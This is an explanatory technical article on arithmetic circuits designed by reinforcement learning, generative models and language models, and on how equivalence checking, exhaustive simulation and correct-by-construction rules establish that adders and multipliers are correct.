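# Arithmetic circuits and logic netlists designed by machine learning and checked for equivalence

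## Circuits, specifications and the roles of optimizer and checker

Arithmetic circuits are the parts of a computer chip that add, multiply, divide and compare numbers. Engineers have searched for smaller and faster ones since the early days of electronic computing, first by hand and later with programs. In recent years they have also used machine learning, in the form of reinforcement learning (a program improves by trial and reward), generative neural networks, and language models that write hardware code. All of these sometimes produce wrong circuits. *Circuit Transformer* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that when earlier neural networks wrote out circuits directly, between 16 and 70 per cent of the results broke the specification, depending on the model and the data set. The method is usable for chip design despite such error rates because a digital circuit has an exactly defined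 function, and a separate program can often establish whether a proposed circuit computes it.

### Gates, netlists and the full adder

A logic gate has one or two inputs and one output, each carrying a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. An inverter, or NOT gate, swaps 0 and 1. A combinational circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops or memory, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs. Processors also contain registers, which hold values from one clock tick to the next, but the arithmetic happens in the combinational logic between them.

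The full adder is the standard small example. It adds three bits, normally the two digits in one column of a binary sum and the carry from the column to the right. The total lies between 0 and 3, so the circuit needs two output bits.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | carry | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
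| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table fixes the function and leaves the gates open. Averkov, Belova and colleagues (2025), in *Cirbo*, which presents an open-source tool for building and shrinking circuits, give a version with five gates, one per line:

```
a     = x1 XOR x2
b     = x2 XOR x3
c     = a OR b
sum   = a XOR x3
carry = c XOR sum
```

For the input 1, 1, 0 the lines give a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, sum = 0 and carry = 1, so the output is binary 10, or two. A netlist is a list like this of every gate and the wires that feed it. The usual textbook full adder is a different netlist of the same size. It computes the sum with two XOR gates in series and the carry as (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND (x1 XOR x2)).

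Designers usually write register-transfer code, a textual description of the hardware, rather than netlists. In Verilog, the usual language, a full adder takes one line: `assign {carry, sum} = x1 + x2 + x3;`. Logic synthesis then translates the code into gates and optimizes the circuit for size and speed. The last step of synthesis maps these abstract gates onto a library of cells that a particular factory can make.

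In between, most synthesis programs hold the circuit as an and-inverter graph, which has only two-input AND gates, with inverters marked on the wires. This uniformity makes the circuit easy to store and rewrite but requires extra gates. An XOR, for instance, takes three ANDs: one detects the pair 1, 1, another (with inverted inputs) detects the pair 0, 0, and the third outputs 1 when neither pair is detected. The two XORs of the textbook full adder therefore take six AND gates. The carry needs only one more, because two of the six already compute the terms (x1 AND x2) and (x3 AND (x1 XOR x2)). The total of seven is also the smallest count that Averkov and colleagues list. *Inverter Redistribution through Self-Dual and Self-Anti-Dual Function Transformation* (2026) points out that and-inverter graphs are not canonical, meaning that one function has many structurally different graphs. An optimizer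 can therefore search among them for a better one.

### Area, delay and the number of candidates

The literature mostly measures circuits by area and delay. Area is the silicon the circuit occupies, and delay is the time the outputs need to settle after the inputs change, along the slowest path through the gates. A row of 32 full adders, each passing its carry to the next, adds two 32-bit numbers with very few gates, but in the worst case a carry has to travel through all 32 positions. Faster adders compute the carries in parallel, which takes more gates.

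Because small area and low delay are conflicting goals, a search normally ends with a set of designs. The Pareto front is the set of designs that no other design beats on one measure without being worse on another. In *RTLScout*, Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues (2026) had a language model redesign a multiplier for 16-bit floating-point numbers. Runs aimed at reducing area reached 84 square micrometres, and runs aimed at reducing delay reached 1,134 picoseconds, each at the expense of the other measure. To get a single score, researchers often multiply area by delay to give an area-delay product, for which lower is better.

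We can't find the front by listing every circuit, because any function has infinitely many. For example, adding two inverters in a row to a circuit doesn't change its function. Even the sensible circuits are too numerous to list. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) considered only adders that can be described by a prefix graph, a diagram of the order in which the adder combines its carry information. For 32-bit numbers, such a graph has 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 positions where a node may or may not stand, so there are at most 2^465 such adders, or roughly 10^140, although many of the combinations are not legal adders.

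Proving that a circuit is the smallest possible is hard even for small functions. Averkov and colleagues built a database of circuits for the 2,797,112 functions with at most three inputs and three outputs. For several classes of these functions, they have a good and-inverter graph but no proof that a smaller one does not exist. They write that it is infeasible in practice to show that a given function with ten inputs has no circuit of 40 gates. The designs in this field are therefore the best found so far, and a proof that a circuit is correct does not show whether it is the smallest possible.

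### What equivalence means

Let f be the function of the reference circuit, the trusted description of what is wanted, and g the function of a candidate, both with n input bits. The two circuits are equivalent when

f(x) = g(x) for all x in {0,1}^n,

that is, when every output bit agrees on each of the 2^n possible inputs. For the full adder this means eight comparisons of two bits each.

The definition requires a circuit to be correct on every input. Suppose an optimizer replaces the textbook carry with x1 AND (x2 OR x3), which saves one gate out of five. The new circuit agrees with the table in seven rows but fails in the fourth, where it computes 0 + 1 + 1 = 0. The input 0, 1, 1 is a counterexample, which is enough to prove the new circuit wrong, and anyone can confirm it by running both circuits once on that input. The claim that no counterexample exists covers all 2^n inputs and is much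 harder to prove.

For this reason a careful checker has three possible verdicts. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for recovering readable code from bare netlists, uses "equivalent", "not equivalent" and "unknown", and counts a check that runs out of time as unknown. According to the paper, the published implementation of WolFEx, an earlier tool for the same task, returned a positive result when it had found no counterexample within the time limit.

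Some inputs can never occur, and the specification may leave their outputs unspecified. For instance, the sum of six bits is never seven, so the designer of a block that receives this sum can choose whatever output for seven saves gates. Circuits with registers need a stronger definition of equivalence, which compares outputs over sequences of clock ticks, because their outputs depend on earlier inputs. Equivalence is always relative to the reference circuit, so an equivalent candidate also contains any mistake in the reference.

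### Who proposes and who decides

An optimizer proposes a circuit, and a checker compares it with a reference circuit and accepts or rejects it. The optimizer may be an engineer, a synthesis program with fixed rules, a reinforcement-learning agent or a language model. The checker's decision doesn't depend on the source of the proposal, so an optimizer that is wrong nine times out of ten can still be worth running.

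In Tang and colleagues' system, a language model suggests simpler versions of a piece of hardware code. A suggestion replaces the current version only if it passes the equivalence check and scores better on a measure of code size. A wrong proposal wastes only the computing time used to make and reject it. Arnold and colleagues report spending about $65 on their multiplier, including $52.55 on calls to the language model and $0.41 on verification.

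A failed check can also lead to a correction. For one netlist, Tang and colleagues' language model wrote code that failed the check. The model then queried the circuit's behaviour near a suspicious boundary. The circuit treated an intermediate sum of 511 as 511 but a sum of 512 as −512, because it read the 10-bit result as a signed number. The code passed once it did the same.

*Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026) applies this arrangement to the synthesis program itself. Coding agents rewrite ABC, the most widely used open-source program for logic synthesis research, and formal equivalence checking provides the feedback on correctness.

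The checker must not accept wrong circuits, so a neural network is a poor choice for the final check. Researchers have trained networks to predict whether two pieces of hardware code are equivalent, but according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), such a predictor serves mainly as a filter before a formal check, because statistical classification cannot guarantee that the two agree on every input.

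### Three grounds for believing a circuit correct

A circuit can be correct by construction, meaning that the optimizer only takes steps that cannot change the function. This suits adders because the operation that combines carry information is associative, so the grouping of the terms does not affect the answer and every legal prefix graph yields a correct adder. Roy and colleagues' agent can add or delete a node, and a repair routine adds any missing nodes after each move. The resulting adder may be slow or large, but it always adds correctly. Li and colleagues' Circuit Transformer gets a similar guarantee for arbitrary small functions. It writes a circuit symbol by symbol, starting at the outputs, and gives the unfinished parts the value "unknown". Before each symbol, a filter removes every choice that would already force a wrong output on some input.

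Confidence that the circuit is correct depends here on the rules and the software that applies them. A bug in the repair routine, or in the program that turns the graph into gates, would go unnoticed without a further check. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) combines rules with formal proof. A language model proposes each design decision, and the system applies it only after formally verifying that step.

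The most direct way to check equivalence is exhaustive simulation, in which a program runs the candidate on every input and compares each output with the reference. It needs no theory and works on any form of the circuit that can be simulated, including the final gates. Arnold and colleagues simulated every multiplier on their Pareto front with all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) pairs of 16-bit inputs. Tang and colleagues did the same for 100 functions with 8 to 16 input bits, a total of 4,548,864 inputs. The method is limited because each extra input bit doubles the work. At a billion inputs per second, 2^32 cases would take about four seconds, but the 2^64 cases of a 32-bit adder would take 585 years.

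A formal equivalence proof covers all the inputs without testing them one at a time. The usual method joins the two circuits into a miter, a larger circuit that outputs 1 exactly when their outputs differ. Averkov and colleagues show a miter made from two full adders with different gates. A SAT solver, a program that either finds an input that makes a logical formula true or proves that none exists, then searches for an input that makes the miter output 1. If it proves there is none, the circuits are equivalent. Among the 30 netlists for which Tang and colleagues obtained formal proofs, one has 830 input bits and so about 10^250 possible inputs, too many for simulation to cover a meaningful fraction. However, a proof attempt may never finish, which is a well-known problem with multipliers.

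### Why a sample of inputs is weaker

Engineers usually check hardware with a testbench instead, a program that feeds the circuit chosen or random inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Any error it finds is real, but finding none doesn't rule out errors on the inputs it didn't try.

Errors in arithmetic circuits can be so rare that random testing is likely to miss them. In 1994 the division instruction of Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers for some operands. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the flaw to 16 missing entries in a lookup table, of which only five caused wrong results. Intel estimated that the flaw affected a fraction 1.14 × 10^−10 of operand pairs, or about one in nine billion (Microprocessor Report, 1994). At that rate, a million random tests have about one chance in 9,000 of finding the error, and a billion tests still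 miss it about nine times out of ten.

In *NotSoTiny*, Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) compared testbenches with formal checks. They took hardware designs that hobbyists and researchers had submitted for manufacture, removed one module from each, and had language models write a replacement. Code that compiled passed the projects' own testbenches 95 to 97 per cent of the time, but only 20 to 23 per cent of the best models' answers passed a formal equivalence check. Passing these testbenches was therefore almost no evidence that the code was correct. The gap overstates the case against testing in general, because these tests were poor; the median testbench exercised about 67 per cent of its design and contained a single assertion. The formal method can also fail to prove some equivalences that do hold, since many of the designs have memory.

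Published results on machine-designed circuits rest on different kinds of evidence of correctness, sometimes within one paper, so a figure for area or delay should be reported with the evidence that the circuit is correct. Arnold and colleagues, for example, tested each candidate multiplier during the search on about 18.9 million selected input pairs, which was quick enough to repeat constantly, and tested the designs they reported on all 2^32 pairs. Their 32-bit floating-point adder has too many possible inputs for exhaustive testing, so they tested it on 16 million selected pairs out of 2^64. For a separate set of 14 small benchmark designs, they ran formal equivalence checks on the best results, except in two cases with 32-bit multipliers, which they tested on a million simulated inputs instead.

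## Adders designed by reinforcement learning and generative models

The learned optimizers described here all search among legal prefix graphs, every one of which yields a correct adder because of the way an adder combines its carries.

### Carry logic and prefix graphs

An adder starts by computing two bits for every column i of the sum, from the digits aᵢ and bᵢ:

gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ,  pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ.

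If gᵢ is 1, both digits are 1 and the column generates a carry, whether or not it receives one. If pᵢ is 1, exactly one digit is 1 and the column propagates, sending out a carry only when it receives one. If gᵢ and pᵢ are both 0, no carry leaves the column. The carry out of column i is cᵢ = gᵢ ∨ pᵢcᵢ₋₁, where ∨ is OR and a product is AND, and the sum digit is sᵢ = pᵢ XOR cᵢ₋₁.

A block of neighbouring columns behaves like a single column, so one pair (g, p) describes it too. To join a block (g, p) with the block (g′, p′) on its right, the adder computes

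(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g ∨ pg′, pp′).

The joined block generates a carry if its left half does, or if its right half does and the left half passes the carry on. It propagates only if both halves do. The operator ∘ is associative. For three blocks, (x ∘ y) ∘ z and x ∘ (y ∘ z) both multiply out to

(g₁ ∨ p₁g₂ ∨ p₁p₂g₃, p₁p₂p₃).

An adder can therefore group the blocks in any way but must keep them in order, because (1, 0) ∘ (0, 0) = (1, 0), while (0, 0) ∘ (1, 0) = (0, 0).

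A prefix graph records one choice of grouping. Its node i:j stands for the combined pair for columns i down to j. The input nodes are i:i, and the output nodes are i:0, whose g bit is the carry cᵢ. Every non-input node combines an upper parent i:k with a lower parent (k−1):j, so the two blocks meet without a gap or an overlap. The inputs are correct by definition, and a node is correct if both its parents are, so by induction the outputs are correct. This holds for any choice of k at any node and for any number of extra nodes, so every legal graph adds correctly.

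Take 11 + 6, or 1011 + 0110 in binary. From column 3 down to column 0, the pairs are (0,1), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,1). The ripple-carry graph works from right to left:

```
1:0 = (1,0) ∘ (0,1) = (1,0)
2:0 = (0,1) ∘ 1:0   = (1,0)
3:0 = (0,1) ∘ 2:0   = (1,0)
```

The carries out of columns 0 to 3 are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The sum digits come to 0001 with a carry of 1 in front, which is 10001, or 17. A second graph adds the node 3:2:

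```
1:0 = (1,0) ∘ (0,1) = (1,0)
3:2 = (0,1) ∘ (0,1) = (0,1)
2:0 = (0,1) ∘ 1:0   = (1,0)
3:0 = 3:2 ∘ 1:0     = (1,0)
```

This version computes the same carries with four operations instead of three, but the first two can run at the same time, and so can the last two. The longest chain therefore shrinks from three operations to two.

For wider numbers, engineers have long used a few regular graphs. Jayasuriya, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Discovery*, built the 32-bit versions with one cell library. The ripple-carry adder has 31 nodes in 31 levels and takes 1.219 nanoseconds. Sklansky's 1960 graph has 80 nodes in only five levels, but one node has to drive 16 others, which slows it down. Kogge and Stone's 1973 graph also has five levels and spreads the load better, but it needs 129 nodes. It takes 0.362 nanoseconds. Brent and Kung's 1982 graph has 57 nodes in eight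 levels. Irregular graphs, which engineers would not draw by hand, offer other combinations of size and depth, both between and beyond these.

### How PrefixRL searches

Roy and colleagues at NVIDIA store a graph for N-bit numbers in an N × N grid, where a 1 in row i and column j means that node i:j is present. The inputs fill the diagonal and the outputs fill column 0, and the agent can't change either. Each move adds or deletes one node in the remaining positions, of which a 64-bit adder has 1,953.

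The grid alone describes the whole graph because a fixed rule determines each node's parents. The upper parent of node i:j is the node in the same row with the next higher second number. If that node is i:k, the lower parent must be (k−1):j. Every row contains its input node, so an upper parent always exists, and the only possible error is a missing lower parent.

If the agent adds node 3:1 to the 4-bit ripple-carry graph, the node's upper parent is 3:3, so its lower parent must be 2:1. That node is absent, so the repair routine adds it. The graph now has five operations and still three levels. The adder is larger and no faster, but it still adds correctly, and the agent's reward reflects the wasted area. The routine needs only one pass from the highest row to the lowest, because a lower parent always sits in a lower row. The agent may delete only nodes that no other node uses as its lower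 parent, since the routine would immediately restore any others.

After each move the agent receives two rewards, one for area and one for delay:

r = [area(before) − area(after), delay(before) − delay(after)].

From these it learns a function Q, which estimates the future reward of every possible move in a graph, with each step further ahead counting for three quarters as much as the one before. A neural network computes Q from the grid, the level of each node and the number of nodes each one feeds. The network makes separate estimates for area and delay, and the agent picks the move with the best weighted sum of the two. Roy and colleagues separate them because a smaller circuit and a faster one can improve a single score by the same amount, though their graphs look very different.

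Ordinary Q-learning tends to overrate moves, because it takes the highest of many noisy estimates. Double Q-learning reduces the error by using two copies of the network, with parameters θ and θ′. The training target is

y = r + 0.75 · Q(s′, a*; θ′),

where s′ is the new graph and a* is the move that the current network θ ranks highest in it. An older copy, θ′, supplies the value. Each agent has one fixed weighting of area against delay, so Roy and colleagues trained agents with 15 different weightings to cover the Pareto front.

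Measuring area and delay is the slow part of training. A generator program turns each new graph into gates, and a physical synthesis tool called OpenPhySyn then resizes gates, duplicates some of them and inserts amplifying buffers to meet a target delay. The tool does this for four target delays, and the training program interpolates a curve between the results. This takes about 36 seconds per graph for a 64-bit adder. Roy and colleagues accepted the computing time because agents they trained on simple formulas for area and delay produced adders that did poorly after synthesis.

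A 64-bit run of 500,000 moves took about five days with 192 processes running synthesis in parallel, and would have taken around 44 days without the parallel set-up. NVIDIA's July 2022 blog post, *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, says the 64-bit case took over 32,000 GPU hours to train, with 256 CPUs for each GPU. Roy and colleagues list 14 GPUs for this case, or about 1,700 GPU hours over five days, so the larger figure probably covers many agents.

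### Savings, and the adders in NVIDIA's chips

Roy and colleagues' learned adders formed a better Pareto front than the alternatives at both 32 and 64 bits. At 32 bits, Roy and colleagues compared them with the regular designs of Sklansky, Kogge and Stone, and Brent and Kung, and with adders found by two search methods. One was simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer bad moves over time, and the other was an exhaustive search of a space narrowed by hand-written rules. At 64 bits, they compared them with the regular designs and 1,100 adders from an earlier machine-learning method.

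This work is best known for its largest area savings, 16.0 per cent at 32 bits and 30.2 per cent at 64 bits, but each was achieved at a single, very tight delay target (0.293 and 0.347 nanoseconds respectively). Over most of the range, the 32-bit adders saved only 2 to 8 per cent. The 64-bit gains are more robust, with savings of 12 to 20 per cent throughout the middle of the area-delay curve, where both area and delay are moderate.

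All of these measurements use a freely available 45-nanometre cell library. To test whether the gains would hold in industry, Roy and colleagues synthesised seven of the adders with a commercial tool and an 8-nanometre library, without retraining the agents. The adders were smaller and faster than Sklansky's and the tool's own at every delay target except the lowest. They did worse at that target, which would matter most to a designer who needs the fastest possible adder. However, the agents had never trained on the 8-nanometre cells, and the adders were designed on the assumption that all input bits arrive at the same time.

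In a later post, NVIDIA reported a 64-bit adder 25 per cent smaller than a commercial tool's at the same delay. It also reported that its Hopper generation of graphics processors has nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. An instance is one copy of a circuit on the chip, so there may be far fewer distinct designs, but NVIDIA doesn't say how many. In 2026 the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described the adders as "bizarre" and 20 to 30 per cent better than human designs, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*.

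### What legality does not cover

Roy and colleagues rely on the legality of the graphs to ensure that their adders are correct. They report no separate equivalence check of the finished netlists, and the blog post doesn't describe how NVIDIA verified the circuits that went into Hopper. The proof from associativity covers only the graphs, so the correctness of the netlists also depends on the repair routine, the generator and the synthesis tool working properly.

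The generator needs the most careful checking. Inverting gates are usually smaller and faster than plain AND and OR gates, so Roy and colleagues' generator alternates between two kinds of them from one level to the next. One level outputs inverted signals, and the next restores them. The generator has to track which signals are inverted, because the two parents of a node are often an odd number of levels apart, in which case one signal arrives inverted and the other doesn't. In the 4-bit ripple-carry graph, for instance, node 2:0 combines an input with node 1:0, which is one level further on. If the generator misses a single inversion, it produces a faulty adder from a legal graph.

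One also has to trust the synthesis tool, and more so in the commercial runs, where Roy and colleagues let it redesign the inverters and XOR gates.

A formal proof would have removed the need to trust the generator and the synthesis tool. Jayasuriya and colleagues supply one for their 32-bit adders. A SAT solver proves that the miter of each netlist and the expression a + b does not output 1 for any of the 2^64 input pairs. They repeat the proof after each netlist is translated into factory cells, so they would detect an error in either the generator or the translation. They still have to trust the solver, the program that builds the miter, and every later step applied to the circuit.

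### Other ways to keep graphs legal

Later systems kept the prefix graph and changed the search method. *CircuitVAE* (Song, Swope and colleagues, 2024), from a largely NVIDIA group that includes Roy, also kept the grid and the repair step. One neural network, the encoder, turns each grid into a latent vector, a list of numbers that can vary smoothly, and a second, the decoder, turns such vectors back into grids. A third network uses the vector to predict a score that combines the circuit's area and delay, where lower is better. The program can then follow the slope of the predicted score downhill, which it could not do on a grid, where a node is either present or absent. It decodes points along the way, inserts any missing parents, has the circuits synthesized and retrains the networks on the measured scores.

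The weak point is the cost predictor, which is accurate only near the adders in its training data. Left alone, the downhill search runs off to vectors where the predicted cost is low and the real cost is high. Song and colleagues therefore minimize

f(z) − γ log p(z),

where f(z) is the predicted cost of the vector z and p(z) is its probability under a bell curve centred on the training data. If γ is too small the search leaves the region the predictor knows, and if it is too large the search hardly explores. A bad prediction only wastes a synthesis run, because the reported area and delay always come from the synthesis tool.

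Song and colleagues also used the method to design circuits that convert Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in one bit, to ordinary binary. The conversion combines bits with XOR, which is also associative, so the same graphs work and only the way they are turned into gates changes.

*PrefixGPT* (Ding, Ning and colleagues, 2026) prevents illegal graphs instead of repairing them. It represents an adder as a sequence that lists the coordinates of each node in the grid, row by row, from the diagonal towards column 0. A small neural network of the kind used for text generates this sequence one coordinate at a time. Before each step, a mask sets the probability of every illegal continuation to zero.

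The mask follows from the parent rule. When a row has reached column 0, the next node can only be the input node of the next row. Otherwise the node just written, i:k, becomes the upper parent of the next node, i:j, which is allowed only if its lower parent, (k−1):j, is already in the sequence. For example, if row 2 contains 2:2 and 2:0 and the network has just written 3:3, it may continue with 3:2 or 3:0, but not 3:1, because 2:1 is missing. PrefixRL would accept 3:1 and add 2:1 afterwards. Generation can't get stuck, because every finished row contains its output node, so the network can always move to column 0.

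Ding and colleagues first trained the network on a million random legal adders and then rewarded it for a low area-delay product. After the first stage, almost all the graphs it produced were legal even without the mask. The mask guarantees that all of them are legal, but this guarantee covers only the graphs. Ding and colleagues report no equivalence check, and neither do Roy and colleagues or Song and colleagues.

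A general-purpose language model has more trouble with such graphs. In *PrefixAgent*, Zuo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier system in which a language model wrote whole adders as text. Beyond 16 bits it produced no valid new designs, and otherwise it mostly returned ripple-carry adders or copies of its starting point. In their own system, the language model only selects the changes, and ordinary programs make them.

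The work has two phases. In the first, the model arranges the backbone, the tree of nodes that computes the last carry. For a 16-bit adder, this reduces the number of possibilities from about 10^48 to about a million. The only move replaces (x ∘ y) ∘ z with x ∘ (y ∘ z) or the reverse, so the backbone stays correct. A program then adds the nodes for the other carries. In the second phase, the model reads a timing report and picks a node to improve. A tool inserts a node to shorten the path or relieve an overloaded node, or it copies the overloaded node. After every such step, a validator checks that the graph is legal, which takes milliseconds.

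Zuo and colleagues took their training examples of good decisions from an e-graph, a data structure that stores many equivalent expressions at once, with associativity as its only rewriting rule. From it they extracted 815 sequences of moves leading from a plain serial backbone to a better one, and a second language model wrote a justification for each move. The adders' correctness doesn't depend on whether those justifications are sound, because Zuo and colleagues use the open-source program ABC to check every finished adder for equivalence.

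### How large the gains are

Song and colleagues compared four search methods on 64-bit adders, with fewer than 70,000 synthesis runs for each. With a cost function that gave delay a weight of 0.66, CircuitVAE's best adder had a median area of 572 square micrometres and a delay of 0.360 nanoseconds, compared with 650 square micrometres and 0.368 nanoseconds for PrefixRL's. CircuitVAE usually needed less than half as many runs as the other methods to reach the same quality. In a test with 31-bit adders for a real 8-nanometre design, using the actual arrival times of the input bits, CircuitVAE's adders beat both the commercial tool's adders and the common human designs.

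In the same comparison, a genetic algorithm, which only mutates and recombines the grids, did better than PrefixRL at all three weightings that Song and colleagues tried. Their smaller budget partly explains this, since Roy and colleagues had let their 64-bit agents make 500,000 moves. PrefixRL may need the larger budget to perform well.

Ding and colleagues used PrefixGPT to find a 48-bit adder with an area-delay product 7.7 per cent below the best from ArithTree, a tree-search method, and 15.1 per cent below PrefixRL's best. They also report an average product up to 79.1 per cent lower than ArithTree's. This average covers every design the programs tried, including the failures, so it shows that PrefixGPT wastes few attempts, but only the best design would be used in a chip. PrefixGPT also depends less than PrefixRL on a good starting design. When PrefixRL started from a random 48-bit graph,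 it found no adder within any of the three depth limits that Ding and colleagues set.

Zuo and colleagues tested adders whose input bits arrive at different times, as happens when other logic feeds the adder. PrefixAgent produced the smallest adder in seven of eight cases, and at 64 bits its adders were up to 11.3 per cent smaller than those from the best competing method. The competing methods were limited to 5,000 attempts per case, and Zuo and colleagues had rebuilt PrefixRL and CircuitVAE themselves, so those two may have performed worse than they could. Against a commercial synthesis tool, the saving was 3 to 6 per cent. The area saving was smaller still in an array of 256 units that multiply and accumulate 16-bit numbers, where the new adders reduced area by 2.9 per cent and delay by 10 per cent with open-source tools, but by only 1.6 and 0.4 per cent with commercial ones.

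Percentages from different papers are hard to compare because each group measures with its own tools. Jayasuriya and colleagues put several 32-bit adders through the same process, including placement of the gates on the chip. Their system, SteerGenSE, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to restore randomly damaged designs. It partly damages a good adder, restores it into a slightly different one, and keeps the new adder if it is better.

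| 32-bit adder | Levels | Nodes | Delay (ns) | Area (µm²) | Area × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brent–Kung | 8 | 57 | 0.464 | 264 | 122.6 |
| Sklansky | 5 | 80 | 0.406 | 322 | 130.9 |
| Kogge–Stone | 5 | 129 | 0.362 | 457 | 165.4 |
| ArithTree, fastest | 6 | 73 | 0.342 | 320 | 109.6 |
| ArithTree, balanced | 6 | 69 | 0.356 | 294 | 104.6 |
| PrefixGPT, lowest product | 10 | 57 | 0.516 | 269 | 138.8 |
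| SteerGenSE, fastest | 5 | 96 | 0.302 | 373 | 112.8 |
| SteerGenSE, balanced | 7 | 63 | 0.364 | 280 | 102.0 |

SteerGenSE's fastest adder has 17 per cent less delay and 18 per cent less area than the Kogge–Stone adder, but Kogge–Stone is a weak baseline for area. Compared with ArithTree's fastest adder, it is 12 per cent faster and 17 per cent larger, which is more a different trade-off than an advance. The two methods' balanced designs differ by 2.5 per cent in area-delay product.

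PrefixGPT's result is surprising because Ding and colleagues optimized for exactly this product, yet their adder is larger and slower here than Brent and Kung's from 1982. They measured area and delay after logic synthesis, without placing the gates, and their synthesis program may have restructured the circuits. The table also comes from a competitor. Zuo and colleagues, who placed the gates as well, found PrefixGPT competitive with the other methods at small widths.

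It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning. When Jayasuriya and colleagues replaced their learned changes with random ones but kept the diffusion model's starting designs, the best adder was slightly faster (0.312 versus 0.320 nanoseconds), although the Pareto front shrank from 22 designs to 8. They attribute this to the grid representation, in which a random edit usually still gives a usable adder. Their analog amplifiers have no such representation, and random changes to them left no circuit that the simulator could score.

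## Multipliers designed by learned search

Multiplying two N-bit numbers by the school method produces N rows of bits. An adder combines only two rows, but a multiplier has to add all N, and the order in which it adds them leaves a lot of room for optimization. The benefit is largest in AI hardware, since multiply-and-accumulate operations can make up more than 99 per cent of the work in conventional deep neural networks, according to *RL-MUL* (Zuo, Ouyang and Ma, 2023).

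### Partial products, compressor tree and final adder

A multiplier for two N-bit numbers has three parts. The partial product generator computes aᵢ AND bⱼ for every pair of bits, which takes N² AND gates. Bit aᵢ has weight 2^i and bⱼ has weight 2^j, so the result belongs in column i + j. The compressor tree then reduces the columns until none holds more than two bits. An ordinary adder, often a prefix adder, sums the two remaining rows. *DOMAC* (Xue, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes more than half of a multiplier's area and delay to the compressor tree. Most learned methods concentrate on this part.

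With 3-bit numbers there are nine partial products, in columns of height 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1:

```
column     4      3      2      1      0
                        a2b0   a1b0   a0b0
                 a2b1   a1b1   a0b1
          a2b2   a1b2   a0b2
height     1      2      3      2      1
```

In 7 × 7, all nine bits are 1. Column 2 has three bits, one too many, so a full adder replaces them with a sum bit of 1 in column 2 and a carry of 1 in column 3. Column 3 now has three bits, so a second full adder does the same and passes a carry to column 4. Every column now holds one or two bits, which form the rows 11111 and 10010. The final adder computes 31 + 18 = 49.

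Another tree gives the same product. While the full adder works on column 2, a half adder, which adds only two bits, can combine the two original bits of column 3. No signal then passes through more than one compressor, whereas the first tree had two in series, but the final adder has two bits to add in column 3 instead of one.

### Why every such tree multiplies correctly

Let V be the total value of all the bits in the columns, with each bit in column i counting 2^i. At the start,

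V = Σᵢ Σⱼ 2^(i+j) aᵢbⱼ = A × B.

A full adder with inputs x, y and z produces a sum s and a carry c such that x + y + z = s + 2c. In column i, therefore,

2^i (x + y + z) = 2^i s + 2^(i+1) c.

The two new bits have the same total value as the three old ones, so V doesn't change. A half adder satisfies the same equation with z = 0. By induction, V stays equal to A × B after any number of compressors, in any order and in any columns. If the tree ends with at most two bits per column, the final adder outputs the product. A carry out of the highest column can be ignored because it has weight 2^(2N) and the product is less than that, so the carry is always 0.

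The proof assumes that every compressor receives bits that exist and that no bit gets lost or counted twice. An optimizer can test most of this by counting. If column j starts with pⱼ partial products and has fⱼ full adders and hⱼ half adders, it ends with

rⱼ = pⱼ + fⱼ₋₁ + hⱼ₋₁ − 2fⱼ − hⱼ

bits, because a full adder removes two bits from its own column, a half adder removes one, and each sends one carry to the left. The result has to be 1 or 2. Three bits would not fit into the final adder. Zero is impossible in a real circuit, since every compressor leaves its sum bit behind, so a count of zero means that some compressor is short of an input.

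### RL-MUL: editing an existing tree

Zuo, Ouyang and Ma describe RL-MUL as the first use of reinforcement learning for multipliers. Its state is a table with two numbers for each column, fⱼ and hⱼ. A fixed rule turns the table into a tree, so each table corresponds to exactly one tree. The rule works from the rightmost column to the left and, at each stage, places as many full adders as possible before any half adders. The agent processes the tree as an image-like grid, using a neural network designed for image recognition.

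The search starts from a Wallace tree, a standard design from 1964. In each column, the agent can add a half adder, delete one, replace a full adder with a half adder, or replace a half adder with a full adder. This gives 8N moves for an N-bit multiplier, or 128 for a 16-bit one. A mask rules out moves that would remove an adder the column doesn't have or leave the column with zero or three bits.

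A move can still leave the next column with too many or too few bits by changing the number of carries it receives. Suppose the 3-bit tree has a half adder in column 2 and a full adder in column 3, and the agent adds a half adder in column 1. Column 2 now gets an extra carry and would end with 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 bits. The repair routine replaces its half adder with a full adder, leaving 2 bits. Both kinds of compressor send out one carry, so column 3 is unaffected and the repair stops. If there is no half adder to replace, the routine adds a full adder, whose extra carry may require another repair further left. If a column has too few bits, the routine deletes a compressor.

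After each move, the program synthesizes the multiplier under four different delay targets and computes

cost = Σ areaₖ + w Σ delayₖ,

where k runs over the four targets. The reward is the fall in cost. PrefixRL keeps area and delay apart in its estimates, whereas RL-MUL adds them into one number. A run has 3,000 moves. At 16 bits each takes about 20 seconds, according to the group's 2024 slides on RL-MUL, so a run lasts roughly 17 hours.

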